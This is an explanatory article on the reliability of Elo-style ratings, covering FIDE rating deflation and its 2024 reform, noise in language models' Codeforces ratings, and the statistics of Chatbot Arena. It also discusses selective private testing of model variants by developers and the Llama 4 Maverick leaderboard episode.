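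Whether shrinkage helps or harms depends on how noisy the ratings were to begin with. The table continues the earlier example, in which the standard deviation is 300 points for true strengths and 100 for rating errors. It keeps the same pair of players and varies only the shrinkage.

| Shrinkage | Published gap | Predicted score | Average actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 90.9% | 86.6% |
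| 10% | 360 | 88.8% | 86.6% |
| 20% | 320 | 86.3% | 86.6% |
| 30% | 280 | 83.4% | 86.6% |

Noisy ratings without shrinkage therefore overstate favorites, the reverse of the favorite-longshot bias, while too much shrinkage understates them, as racetrack odds do. Imaginary draws affect ratings much as random bets affect a pool, because both move the prediction toward an even split. The resemblance is only in the direction of the error, since the rating error doesn't come from anyone liking risk or misjudging a small chance, and the person running the ratings can reverse the error by changing the amount of shrinkage.

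Favorites do worse than the rating formula predicts in some data and better in others. Berg also examined nearly 100,000 games between chess programs rated above 2900, where the favorites did better than predicted. Berg gives no cause. Excessive shrinkage would have this effect, but so would anything else that made the published rating gaps too small.

### Inflation, deflation and isolated groups

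Noise could not explain FIDE's recent shortfall, and Sonas attributed it to deflation, the downward drift in ratings that Elo had described. For example, a junior who plays at a strength of 1400 might enter the list at 1200 and meet an opponent accurately rated 1400. Based on their ratings, the opponent should score 76 percent, but the two are equally strong, so the opponent averages 50 percent. With K = 20, the opponent loses about 5 rating points per game on average. The opponent is then slightly underrated and will take points from others in the same way.

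In this example, the junior gains about 10 points per game because newcomers have K = 40, so the game adds points to the pool overall. However, juniors mostly play other juniors. When both players have K = 40, one player's gain equals the other's loss, even if both are improving.

Deflation starts at the bottom of the list and reaches the top last because the best players mostly play each other. In the meantime, the gaps between ratings widen, which distorts predictions in a way that an equal fall in every rating would not. Sonas therefore considered "downward expansion" a more accurate name.

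The best evidence comes from new players' results. From 2010 to 2013, players who started between 1100 and 1199 gained an average of 22 points in their first 15 games, so their first ratings were probably too low. Those who started above 2000 lost points. The two groups roughly balanced each other until FIDE made it easier to get a rating. From 2015, the most common starting ratings were between 1000 and 1199, and far more players entered too low than too high.

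Sonas also pointed out that the number of players rated 2200 or above stayed between 20,000 and 21,000 every January from 2010 to 2024, while the number of weaker players grew rapidly. This is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how many players should have reached that level. Inflation, the opposite concern, is hard to establish for the same reason. In 2009, 33 players were rated above 2700, compared with one player thirty years earlier, and Sonas asked whether players had improved or only their ratings had risen, which the rating list alone cannot show.

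FIDE (2024) changed its rules on March 1, 2024. Every player between 1000 and 2000 received a one-time increase of

0.4 × (2000 − rating).

FIDE raised a player at 1000 to 1400 and one at 1500 to 1700, so a gap of 500 points became 300. According to the news report *FIDE adds rating points to more than 300 000 players*, about 350,000 players gained points, while close to 70,000 rated above 2000 kept their old ratings. FIDE also raised the minimum rating from 1000 to 1400, and it now adds two imaginary draws against opponents at 1800 when calculating a newcomer's first rating. Sonas had suggested imaginary draws against opponents at 1600 more than a decade earlier, but FIDE's rating commission thought the number arbitrary.

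The reform applied a lot of shrinkage, but probably not enough to reverse the error. In Sonas's simulation, starting the reform in January 2022 removed about two-thirds of the favorites' shortfall over the next two years. Part of the rest remained because the reform did not change ratings above 2000.

Early independent checks found that the downward pressure on ratings continued. *FIDE rating changes* examined 28,529 players who joined the list between March and October 2024, with an average rating of 1571. A similar group in 2023 averaged 1331, equivalent to 1599 on the new scale, so newcomers were entering slightly lower despite the imaginary draws. The two groups may have differed in strength, though, and according to the article, seven months is too short a period to draw conclusions from. Its sequel, *FIDE Ratings Revisited*, reported that the average rating fell by about one point a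 month until June 2025. That alone doesn't prove deflation, because about 3,500 new players joined each month, and adding weak players lowers the average even if nobody else's rating changes.

Both articles also found large differences between countries. If all the players in one country were rated 200 points too low, predictions for games within that country would still be correct, and only games against outsiders could reveal the error. Its players would score 76 percent against foreigners with the same ratings. Over time such games move points from one group to the other, but slowly if few players travel.

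*FIDE rating changes* tested this by comparing FIDE's list with the Universal Rating System, which uses games at all speeds from the past six years and gives recent ones more weight. About 220,000 players appeared on both lists. By this measure, players from Sri Lanka, India, Vietnam and Uzbekistan were among the most underrated. This fits results from a 2024 tournament in Sitges, Spain, where only one of about 20 Indian players rated below 2000 finished lower than their rating predicted. The share of young players in a country was the best predictor of how underrated its players were, which fits Sonas's account of deflation. The economist and grandmaster David Smerdon instead emphasized the cost of registering tournaments with FIDE, which leaves players in poorer countries with fewer rated games.

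### Language models on Codeforces

Codeforces is a website that holds programming contests and rates human contestants using a system based on Elo's formula. AI developers have used the same scale to describe how well their language models write programs. The company DeepSeek first reported a rating of 2,029 for its model R1 and later reported 1,530 for the same version. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts from this discrepancy and measures how much a model's rating depends on the testing method.

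Their method compares a model with the people who took part in the original contest. If the model would have finished in place m among n people with ratings r₁ to rₙ, its rating for that contest is the number r that solves

m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400)).

Each term is the chance that one person finishes ahead of the model, so the sum is the expected number of people who finish ahead of it. Suppose 1,000 people enter, all rated 1500. A model in 91st place gets a rating of 1900, one in 240th place gets 1700, and one in 909th place gets 1100. Codeforces ranks entrants by the problems they solve, with penalties for slow solutions and for wrong attempts before a correct one.

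Zheng and colleagues collected 37 contests, with 260 problems, from February to September 2025. Codeforces keeps its official tests secret, so they had a language model write additional test inputs and took the correct outputs from official solutions. They ran five models on eight of the contests, two from each of the site's four divisions, which range from Division 1 (hardest) to Division 4 (easiest). Some incorrect programs may have passed these tests, but this should affect the overall level of the ratings more than the differences between runs.

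| What varied | Largest change in rating | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Order of correct and wrong attempts | 394 points | Qwen3 235B |
| Contest division | 1,122 points | DeepSeek v3.1 |
| Repeated run, average of eight contests | 349 points | MiniMax-M2 |
| Repeated run, single contest | 1,348 points | DeepSeek v3.1 |

The order of attempts matters because a tester who generates several programs for each problem must decide which to count first. Zheng and colleagues compared the best case, in which the correct program comes first, with the worst, in which all the wrong programs come first. The typical effect was much smaller than the maximum. For DeepSeek v3.1, it averaged 17 points with three programs per problem and 70 with nine.

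The choice of contests had a larger effect. DeepSeek v3.1 averaged 2070 in Division 2 but 948 in Division 4, and Kimi K2 averaged 2389 in Division 1 but 1501 in Division 4. The formula adjusts for the ratings of the human contestants, so a model's rating should be about the same in every division if one number describes its ability. Ratings in easy contests may be low because many people solve nearly everything, so a single failure drops a model many places. But difficulty does not explain the whole pattern, since DeepSeek v3.1 also received ratings of only 1098 and 909 in Division 1. Some of these differences are due to chance, since there were only two contests per division and DeepSeek v3.1's two ratings in Division 2 were 344 points apart.

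Repeated runs show the noise most directly, because the model and the problems stay the same. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832 in its first run, 1503 in its second and 1483 in its third. By the Elo formula, the first run would have an expected score of 88 percent against the third. Kimi K2 stayed between 1919 and 1948. The largest change came from one Division 1 contest in which DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another.

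Zheng and colleagues did not test whether the gaps between models' ratings predict which model does better in new contests. The chess derivation suggests that the gaps would overstate the favorite's chances. The three MiniMax-M2 averages have a standard deviation of about 196 points. If two models both varied this much, the error in the gap between them would have a standard deviation of about 277 points, and a 400-point lead would mean an expected score of about 84 percent instead of 91. This estimate is rough because it uses only three runs of one unusually erratic model, and the overstatement would be much smaller for models as steady as Kimi K2.

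## Chatbot Arena: from votes to scores

Chatbot Arena, which launched in 2023 and is now called Arena, compares language models with one another, whereas Codeforces ratings compare a model with people who attempted the same problems. A visitor to the Arena website types a prompt, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor then votes for one answer or for a tie, and nobody checks whether the preferred answer is correct.

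Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, every publicly available model normally has the same chance of appearing, though Arena makes adjustments. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to join the leaderboard. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and reports the estimated strengths on the chess rating scale. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Arena set the overall level of the scores by fixing Mixtral 8x7B at 1,114 points.

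Arena uses the confidence intervals of the scores to give every model a rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. The table shows the rank spreads of the top four models, calculated among the ten leading models in a basic fit that LMArena published for votes released in July 2025.

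| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124 | 1118 to 1131 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1098 | 1082 to 1114 | 2 | 2 to 6 |
| Grok 4 | 1093 | 1078 to 1108 | 3 | 2 to 8 |
| o3 | 1079 | 1073 to 1086 | 4 | 2 to 9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly first, but its 31-point lead over Grok 4 means that it should win only 54 percent of their comparisons.

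### Ties

Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 1.37 million votes, of which 20.4 percent were ties.

Suppose A wins 60 of 100 comparisons with B, loses 20 and ties 20. If ties count as half wins, A scores 70 percent and leads by 147 rating points. If ties are dropped, A scores 75 percent and leads by 191. Both gaps are correct, but the smaller one predicts A's average result over all prompts, while the larger one predicts how often A wins when the voter has a preference.

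Statisticians can also treat a tie as a third outcome. In one such model, from 1967, a voter calls a tie when the difference in appeal between two answers falls below a threshold. Ameli and colleagues found that a single threshold fitted the Arena data poorly and let the threshold vary between pairs of models. On the votes used for fitting, their most detailed version reduced the typical error in a pair's predicted number of ties from 104 to 16. On held-back votes, its error was 67, the same as with a single threshold. A version with half as many tie parameters had an error of 32 on the held-back votes.

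### Prompts on which answers look the same

Many ties probably come from prompts that any good model handles well, such as a greeting or a simple question. These prompts can distort scores even if every voter judges perfectly.

Suppose half of all prompts are hard and half are easy. On hard prompts, A leads B by 600 points and B leads C by 600. On easy prompts nobody can tell the three models' answers apart, so every comparison is a tie. A lead of 600 points means winning 96.9 percent of the time, so A's overall score against B is the average of 96.9 and 50, or 73.5 percent. B gets the same score against C. A score of 73.5 percent corresponds to a gap of 177 points.

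If A and C never meet, the Bradley–Terry model adds the two gaps. It puts A 354 points above C and predicts that A will score 88 percent against C. The true figure is 75 percent, because A wins 99.9 percent of the hard prompts but gets only half a point on each easy one. No model can score more than 75 percent on this mixture, but the Bradley–Terry prediction keeps rising toward 100 percent as the rating gap grows.

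If A and C are compared directly, the error spreads to all three pairs. When each pair has the same number of comparisons, the best fit puts neighbors 126 points apart.

| Pair | True score | Prediction if A and C never meet | Prediction if all pairs meet equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 73.5% | 73.5% | 67.4% |
| B against C | 73.5% | 73.5% | 67.4% |
| A against C | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.0% |

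The scores therefore overstate the favorite when the gap is large, which is the reverse of the favorite-longshot bias. When all pairs meet, the scores also understate the favorite when the gap is small. More votes would not help, because the example contains no noise. Dropping the ties would solve the problem here, since the gaps would be 600, 600 and 1,200 points and fit every remaining result exactly. However, the scores would no longer reflect that users can't tell the models apart half the time. Dropping ties would not work if voters who saw no difference picked an answer at random.

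Real prompts also vary in difficulty, though more gradually. In November 2025 Arena added a leaderboard for expert prompts, which make up 5.5 percent of all prompts. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that expert prompts separate models more sharply than other prompts do. The gap between two models on the main leaderboard can therefore widen or narrow because visitors start asking different questions.

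### Uneven sampling

Some models appear in far more comparisons than others. New models have had little time to receive votes, and retired ones no longer receive any. Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to common kinds of comparison and more to rare ones. It claims this keeps the scores unbiased no matter how it chooses which models to show.

Reweighting matters because one strength per model doesn't describe the votes exactly. If it did, any mix of opponents would give the same scores on average, and the weights would only add noise. Arena did find that reweighting widened its confidence intervals. In the example with easy and hard prompts, A leads B by 177 points if A and C never meet and by 126 if all pairs count equally. Reweighting makes 126 the standard answer, so Arena's choice of battles no longer changes the scores. This is an improvement, but the predictions for all three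 pairs are still wrong.

Reweighting also can't replace comparisons that never took place. The data Ameli and colleagues used had 129 models, which form 8,256 possible pairs, and only 3,455 of those pairs had been compared. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the rest through chains of shared opponents.

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, constructed an example in which comparing players through chains of opponents gives the wrong order. Five players have a clear order of strength. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60 percent of games and would do at least as well as player 3 against everyone else, but the two never play each other. Player 3 plays only player 5 and wins 99 percent of the time, which puts player 3 about 798 points above player 5. Player 2 beats player 4 in 70 percent of their games, and player 4 beats player 5 in 51 percent, so player 2 ends up only 154 points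 above player 5. The ratings imply that player 3 would beat player 2 about 98 percent of the time, but the true figure is 40 percent. The ratings exactly match the win rates in the games played, so weighting those games differently would not change them.

### Style, position and shared developers

People may prefer an answer because it is longer or has more headings and bullet points. Arena's style control tries to separate this effect from the rest of a model's appeal. LMArena built it as an extension of the Bradley–Terry model that takes features of each comparison into account. For length alone, the prediction would use

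gap = (A's score − B's score) + b × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer).

The fit estimates b and the scores together from all the votes. Suppose A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with B, which corresponds to a lead of 70 points, and A's answers are usually longer, which accounts for 40 of those points. The style-controlled lead is then 30 points, so A should win 54 percent of the time when both answers have the same length.

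This is useful for someone who wants to know whether A's popularity depends on long answers, but it isn't clearly a more accurate version of the original score. An answer can be longer because it is padded or because it covers more of what the user asked, and the formula adjusts for both in the same way. The effect of style also varies between tasks. In August 2025, Arena found that it differed between search and ordinary chat, and made the plain Bradley–Terry fit the default on its search leaderboard.

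On May 12, 2026, Arena added corrections for two biases in votes from a new source. Since March, it had been turning 10 percent of its direct chats, in which a user talks to one chosen model, into battles between two randomly selected models. Arena began counting votes from these battles in May. It reported that voters favored the answer on the left, and that they favored models from the developer whose model had written the earlier turns of the conversation. Arena added a term for each effect to the fit behind its text, vision, search and document leaderboards, much as style control adds a term for length.

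Correcting for position removes a bias, because the side of the screen has nothing to do with the quality of an answer. The correction probably has a small effect on the scores. If the left side is worth 50 points and each model appears there half the time, a true lead of 200 points becomes 196 in the uncorrected scores.

The advantage for models from the same developer is harder to classify. A user who has chosen one developer's model may like how that developer's models write, or the new answer may fit better with the earlier ones. Without a correction, developers whose models attract many direct chats would gain points because more battles start from their own conversations, so the correction mainly removes a bias. But if a model is better at continuing its predecessor's work, a user who never switches developers would want the score to include that.

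The new votes differ from ordinary ones in more than these two effects. Prompts in direct chats are longer, harder and more often about coding. Arena also discards the battles that users skip, so every remaining vote picks a winner. In the earlier example, 60 wins, 20 losses and 20 ties gave A a lead of 147 points in ordinary battles. If users skipped the battles they would otherwise have called ties, A would lead by 191. Gaps could therefore widen even if no model improved, and corrections for position and developer do not address this.

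| Correction or rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| Left-side term | Removes a bias |
| Same-developer term | Mostly removes a bias |
| Discarding votes on prompts that try to reveal a model's name | Removes a bias |
| Discarding votes from users who seem to vote arbitrarily | Removes a bias toward even results |
| Limiting very common prompts | Changes which prompts count |
| Reweighting battles | Changes which opponents count |
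| Counting ties as half wins | Defines the score as an average result |
| Style control | Redefines the score as preference at equal style |

Arena keeps only some of the votes on the most frequent 0.5 percent of prompts, which removes about 10 percent of all votes. Because people type those prompts often, the remaining votes are less typical of what users ask, but they are probably more useful for telling models apart.

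### How well the model fits

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on 1.49 million Arena votes. They extracted extra information from half of the votes and checked whether it improved the fit to the other half, which it shouldn't if one strength per AI model is enough to explain the votes. Adding the strengths estimated from the first half made no significant difference. Adding either the models' results against particular opponents or their running Elo ratings did improve the fit, so the researchers rejected the Bradley–Terry model.

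With this many votes, a test can detect very small errors. Tang and colleagues also compared how well different systems predicted each vote from earlier ones. They scored the predictions by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, so lower is better.

| Prediction method | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.6931 |
| Elo | 0.6607 |
| Several numbers per model, which allows cycles | 0.6611 |
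| A separate win rate for each pair | 0.6619 |

The more flexible methods did slightly worse than Elo. All of them were only a little better than chance, since most of the variation in votes comes from the prompt, the particular answers and the voter.

Ameli and colleagues got a similar result when they allowed models' performances to vary together, so that two models could be strong on the same prompts. This raised the number of parameters from 129 to 645. The typical error in a pair's number of wins fell from 29.7 to 17.4 on the votes used for fitting, but only from 27.4 to 27.1 on votes they held back. The top ranks were stable across the 12 versions they compared, while lower ranks moved more.

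A more direct test compares two models' head-to-head results with those implied by their shared opponents. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, did this with 1.8 million Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. They excluded ties and plotted the gap between two models in direct votes against the gap implied by their shared opponents. A slope of 1 means the Bradley–Terry model is right on average, and a slope above 1 means favorites do better than it predicts.

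| Relationship between the two models | Slope |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.99 |
| Same developer, different generation | 1.10 |
| Same generation, different size | 1.23 |
| Versions of one model | 1.28 |

The scores had almost no error on average for unrelated models, which accounted for about 89 percent of the votes, but they understated the favorite's advantage when the models were related. Llama 3 70B won 64.7 percent of 7,797 votes against its smaller sibling, Llama 3 8B, but their results against other models implied only 60.3 percent. In points, its lead was 105 based on the direct votes and 73 based on the results against other models.

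Bakshi and colleagues offer an explanation from 1960s research on the psychology of choice. The appeal of a model's answers varies from prompt to prompt. When two models write alike, much of this variation affects both and cancels out, so the vote depends mostly on the few details where they differ. A slightly better model will then win more consistently than it would against a model that writes differently. Ties were also more common between versions of one model (44 percent of votes) than between unrelated models (35 percent). When comparing related models, voters either saw no difference or agreed fairly well on which answer was better.

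The measured similarity of the answers only partly supports this explanation. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, similar wording predicted one-sided results so well that knowing the models were related added almost nothing to the prediction, but in the 2024 data this knowledge still added something. It is also possible that voters differ in their tastes and that related models appeal to the same voters.

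The size of the error depends on how the analyst treats ties. In a full fit without ties, the gaps between versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as their scores implied. When ties counted as half wins, as they do in Arena, the figure was 1.19. Correcting the error moved no model by more than 8 points and barely changed the order. The correction matters mainly to a developer who uses the scores to decide whether a new version beats the old one. In simulations, about 260 direct votes between the two versions were enough to estimate the new version's win rate to within three percentage points. Votes against other models left an error of about 2.5 percentage points, however many there were.

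The scores overstate the weaker model's chance of winning, as in the favorite-longshot bias. But this error arises from similarity between the models, and no comparable error appeared among unrelated models.

The evidence is less complete for large gaps. Because the test leaves out ties, it could not detect the error in the example with easy and hard prompts, where the gaps add up exactly once the ties are gone. It could detect a similar error if voters who saw no difference picked an answer at random. A's direct lead over C would then be 190 points and the implied lead 354, a slope of 0.54. If such random picks were very common, the slope for unrelated models should have been well below 0.99, because pairs with large gaps strongly influence a line through the origin. A milder error at large gaps could still be hidden in the average. Bakshi and colleagues report a slope of 1.08 for the closest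 fifth of unrelated pairs, and random picks would shift the slope for small gaps in that direction, but they give no separate figure for large gaps. Their test therefore does not show whether a model with a predicted score of 88 percent achieves it, least of all under Arena's rule of counting ties as half wins.

Noise explained most of the shortfall in the older chess games. It is unlikely to matter much here, because the errors in the leading scores are only a few points, compared with a hundred or more in the chess examples.

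### How few votes decide the leader

Small errors in scores can decide which model comes first. Huang and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and fitted the scores again. Because they refitted the scores, any change they report is real, but the method can miss smaller sets that would also change the leader.

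| Data | Who judged | Votes removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |
| NBA basketball | Game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |

The two decisive votes in the first row were losses by a version of GPT-4 to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing them moved this version from second place to first, ahead of a slightly newer version. Such upsets have the most influence because they differ most from the expected result. The difference is 0.95 for a loss to a model 500 points weaker, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equal opponent.

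This result is less alarming than it may sound, because the sample was small and old and the top two models were practically tied. Removing two votes at random would almost never have changed the order. Basketball ratings were nearly as sensitive, so the problem isn't specific to AI or to careless voters. A rank spread is meant to show when models are too close to separate. However, Huang and colleagues found cases where intervals identified a single leader and removing a small share of votes eliminated that lead. A confidence interval accounts for chance variation among similar votes, but not for a change in who votes or what they ask.

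Careless votes have a more systematic effect than a few unlucky ones. If 10 percent of voters choose at random, a model that should win 76 percent of its comparisons wins 73.4 percent, and its lead shrinks from 200 to 176 points. Random bets at the racetrack cause the same pull toward an even split. The scores may still predict future votes well, because those will include the same share of random choices. They would be wrong only as a measure of what attentive voters prefer. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which replacing 10 percent of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five ranks. Deliberate manipulation needs fewer votes. In another study they cite, a few hundred false votes among 1.7 million changed the top ranks.

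### The case for preference votes

Arena's rankings are meant to reflect what users need and prefer. Fixed tests are good at measuring particular skills, but Ameli and colleagues argue that they often miss what matters in open-ended conversation. A visitor who asks a real question can judge the answer's usefulness, tone and clarity. Huang and colleagues, despite their criticism, think the method is popular for good reasons, because it needs no experts and combines many people's judgments on a wide range of prompts. An early study by Arena's founders found that users' votes agreed with expert judgments.

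Arena is also unusually open about its methods. It publishes its ranking code and part of its data and keeps a public record of changes, so outsiders can check the procedure. The studies by Bakshi et al., Huang et al. and Tang et al. all relied on data that Arena released.

The main objection is that preference and quality can differ. People often ask questions because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice a confident mistake. Voters may also mark down a model for refusing a harmful request. Many prompts have no objectively better answer. Huang and colleagues point to poetry and film recommendations, where a difference between two strong models may mean little. A single score also averages over people with different tastes, so the top-ranked model need not be the best choice for any particular group.

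MT-bench, the most stable AI ranking in Huang and colleagues' comparison, used 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. The researchers recommend that arenas move in this direction by filtering out uninformative prompts and asking voters how confident they are. Better filtering would make the ranking more reliable and, in the example with easy and hard prompts, correct the predicted win rates. But those rates would apply only to hard prompts. Someone who mostly asks easy questions would see a prediction that A beats B 97 percent of the time, though the two models are practically the same for that person.

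## Private testing and selective release on Chatbot Arena

A Chatbot Arena score can be too high even if every vote is honest. A developer may privately test several versions of a model and publish only the one that scored best, which creates selection bias. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues, including researchers at the AI company Cohere, argued that this practice had distorted the leaderboard. Arena disputed several of their numbers and defended private testing.

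### Private variants before Llama 4

Singh and colleagues collected battles from the site between January and March 2025. Arena hides the names of unreleased models, so the researchers asked each anonymous model who had made it and accepted the answer if it was consistent. They found 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google. The startup Reka had one, and academic labs had none. Meta had another 16 variants on the leaderboard for questions about images, for a total of 43.

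Some of these attributions may be wrong, because models sometimes misidentify their developer. The three months also included the run-up to a major Meta release, so other companies may have tested more variants at other times.

Singh and colleagues called the practice an unstated policy that only a few preferred companies knew about. Arena replied that its rules on pre-release testing had been public since March 2024 and that large companies submit more models because they build more. It had also tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. However, Arena promised that a future version of its policy would explicitly allow every developer to test multiple variants, which suggests the existing rules were unclear on this.

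### How much luck adds

Suppose a model has 3,000 battles against equally strong opponents, with no ties. Its true win rate is 50 percent, and the standard error of the observed rate is 0.5/√3000, or 0.91 percentage points. Near a 50 percent win rate, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the score has a standard error of about 6 points.

A developer who submits several equally good variants and publishes the highest score benefits from luck. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of ten is on average 1.54 standard errors above the center, and the highest of 50 is 2.25 above.

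| Equal variants tested | Gain with 3,000 votes each | Gain with 1,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 10 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 25 points |

Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Ties could explain why this is lower than 14 points, because results vary less when ties count as half wins. If a third of the votes are ties, the gain falls to 11.6 points.

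Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from a simulation, although their paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, Arena objected that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve and that the width the researchers chose for it determined the result. The arithmetic supports Arena. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, more than four times the sampling error with 3,000 votes. Real variants might differ that much, but then most of the gain would come from picking a better variant rather than from luck.

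The researchers also ran an experiment on the live site, submitting two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, since a gap this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. But it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who can choose which score to publish benefits from ordinary noise.

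Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models ranked between them. Noise alone would produce a 38-point gap between two equal models only about 3 percent of the time, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

### What fresh votes remove

Luck in a private test doesn't carry over to new votes. Suppose a developer tests 50 equally strong variants and publishes the one with the highest score, which is 14 points too high after 3,000 votes. If Arena keeps those votes, the excess falls to about 7 points after 3,000 new votes and about 3 points after 12,000. If Arena discards the private votes and starts again, the excess disappears, though the new score has its own noise. Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes in total, so a popular model can collect new votes quickly.

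Variants usually aren't equal in strength, however. Suppose the true strengths of ten variants have a standard deviation of 15 points, and each variant has 3,000 votes. The highest score will then be about 25 points above the variants' average true strength. About 21 of these points come from voters preferring that variant, and only about 4 are luck. Fresh votes will remove the 4 points and leave the 21.

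Arena sees no problem with the remaining advantage. *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that helping to select the best model is part of a benchmark's job, and anyone choosing a chatbot benefits when a developer releases its better version. Singh and colleagues consider the advantage unfair. In one of their simulations, a developer whose models are weaker on average overtakes a stronger rival by choosing among several variants while the rival submits only one.

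Both views are reasonable, because they concern different uses of the score. In the example above, suppose the ten variants are on average 10 points weaker than a rival's only model. The highest-scoring variant will still be about 11 points stronger than the rival's model. Once the leaderboard has enough fresh votes, it will rank the two released models correctly. It will mislead only someone who takes the result as evidence that the first company generally builds better models.

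### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. In the launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted in *llama 4*, Meta advertised an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. This version ranked second, but Meta released a different model to the public. The public version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

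LMArena, as Arena was then called, published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with many emojis. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted, LMArena wrote that Meta should have made clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also promised to update its policies.

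Meta had labeled the model "Experimental", and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules did not specifically forbid customized versions. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

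Luck probably explains little of the fall from 2nd place to 32nd. If 27 equally good variants received 3,000 votes each, the top scorer would gain about 13 points by chance. In the July 2025 ranking, 19 points separated second place from fourth, so a gain of that size near the top is worth a few places. Fresh votes for the experimental version wouldn't have corrected its score, because voters liked its answers. Style control moved it only from second to fifth, so length and formatting seem to account for only part of its appeal. The score was misleading because readers could easily take it as a rating of the public model.

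### Unequal access to data

Developers who test more variants also collect more user prompts. When Singh and colleagues went from testing one variant to testing three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received a combined 29.7 percent.

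Part of this difference came from how often Arena showed each model. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in as many as 34 percent of battles, compared with 3.3 percent for Reka's. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience. It also objected to the figure of 8.8 percent for open-source models' share of the leaderboard, because this left out open-weight models such as Llama. With those included, the share was 40.9 percent.

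Old prompts can help a developer prepare for new ones. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January 2025. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model on mixtures with different amounts of Arena data. An AI judge then chose between each copy's answers and those of Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 prompts from Arena users.

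| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the 112 percent gain the paper emphasizes and equals about 200 points on the rating scale. Arena objected that the experiment used an AI judge and a fixed test instead of live human votes. The experiment therefore can't show how many points a developer would gain on the leaderboard, and companies that already train on similar conversations would probably gain less. But it is good evidence that a model can improve greatly on Arena's kind of prompts without improving on a general test. As with Maverick's style, new votes wouldn't remove this gain.

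### Retired models

Arena stops showing some older models. Singh and colleagues counted 205 models that Arena had almost stopped showing without announcing it, in addition to 47 it had publicly listed as retired. By early 2025, 87.8 percent of open-weight models and 80 percent of proprietary ones were no longer in battles or had become inactive.

A retired model's old results still count, which can distort other models' scores if users start asking different questions. In one of the researchers' simulations, model B beats model D in 90 percent of battles on one type of task but only 20 percent on another. If the two types are equally common, B wins 55 percent overall and leads by 35 points. If D retires after facing only the first type, B's lead is 382 points. This overstates B's advantage over D, and the error spreads to other models through shared opponents. In the simulation, retiring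 D placed model A too low and models B and C too high, although none had changed.

This is pool dependence, and the questions users ask on Arena have changed. Prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9 percent of the total in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025. A model trained to work in many languages might do better today than when it was retired, but its score can't reflect that.

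Removing models also weakens the chains of comparisons that a Bradley–Terry fit needs. In a simulation with seven models and 2,000 battles, restricting which pairs could be compared put four models in the wrong rank. The researchers warned that removals could break Arena's network of comparisons in this way, but they did not show that this had happened.

### Arena's current rules

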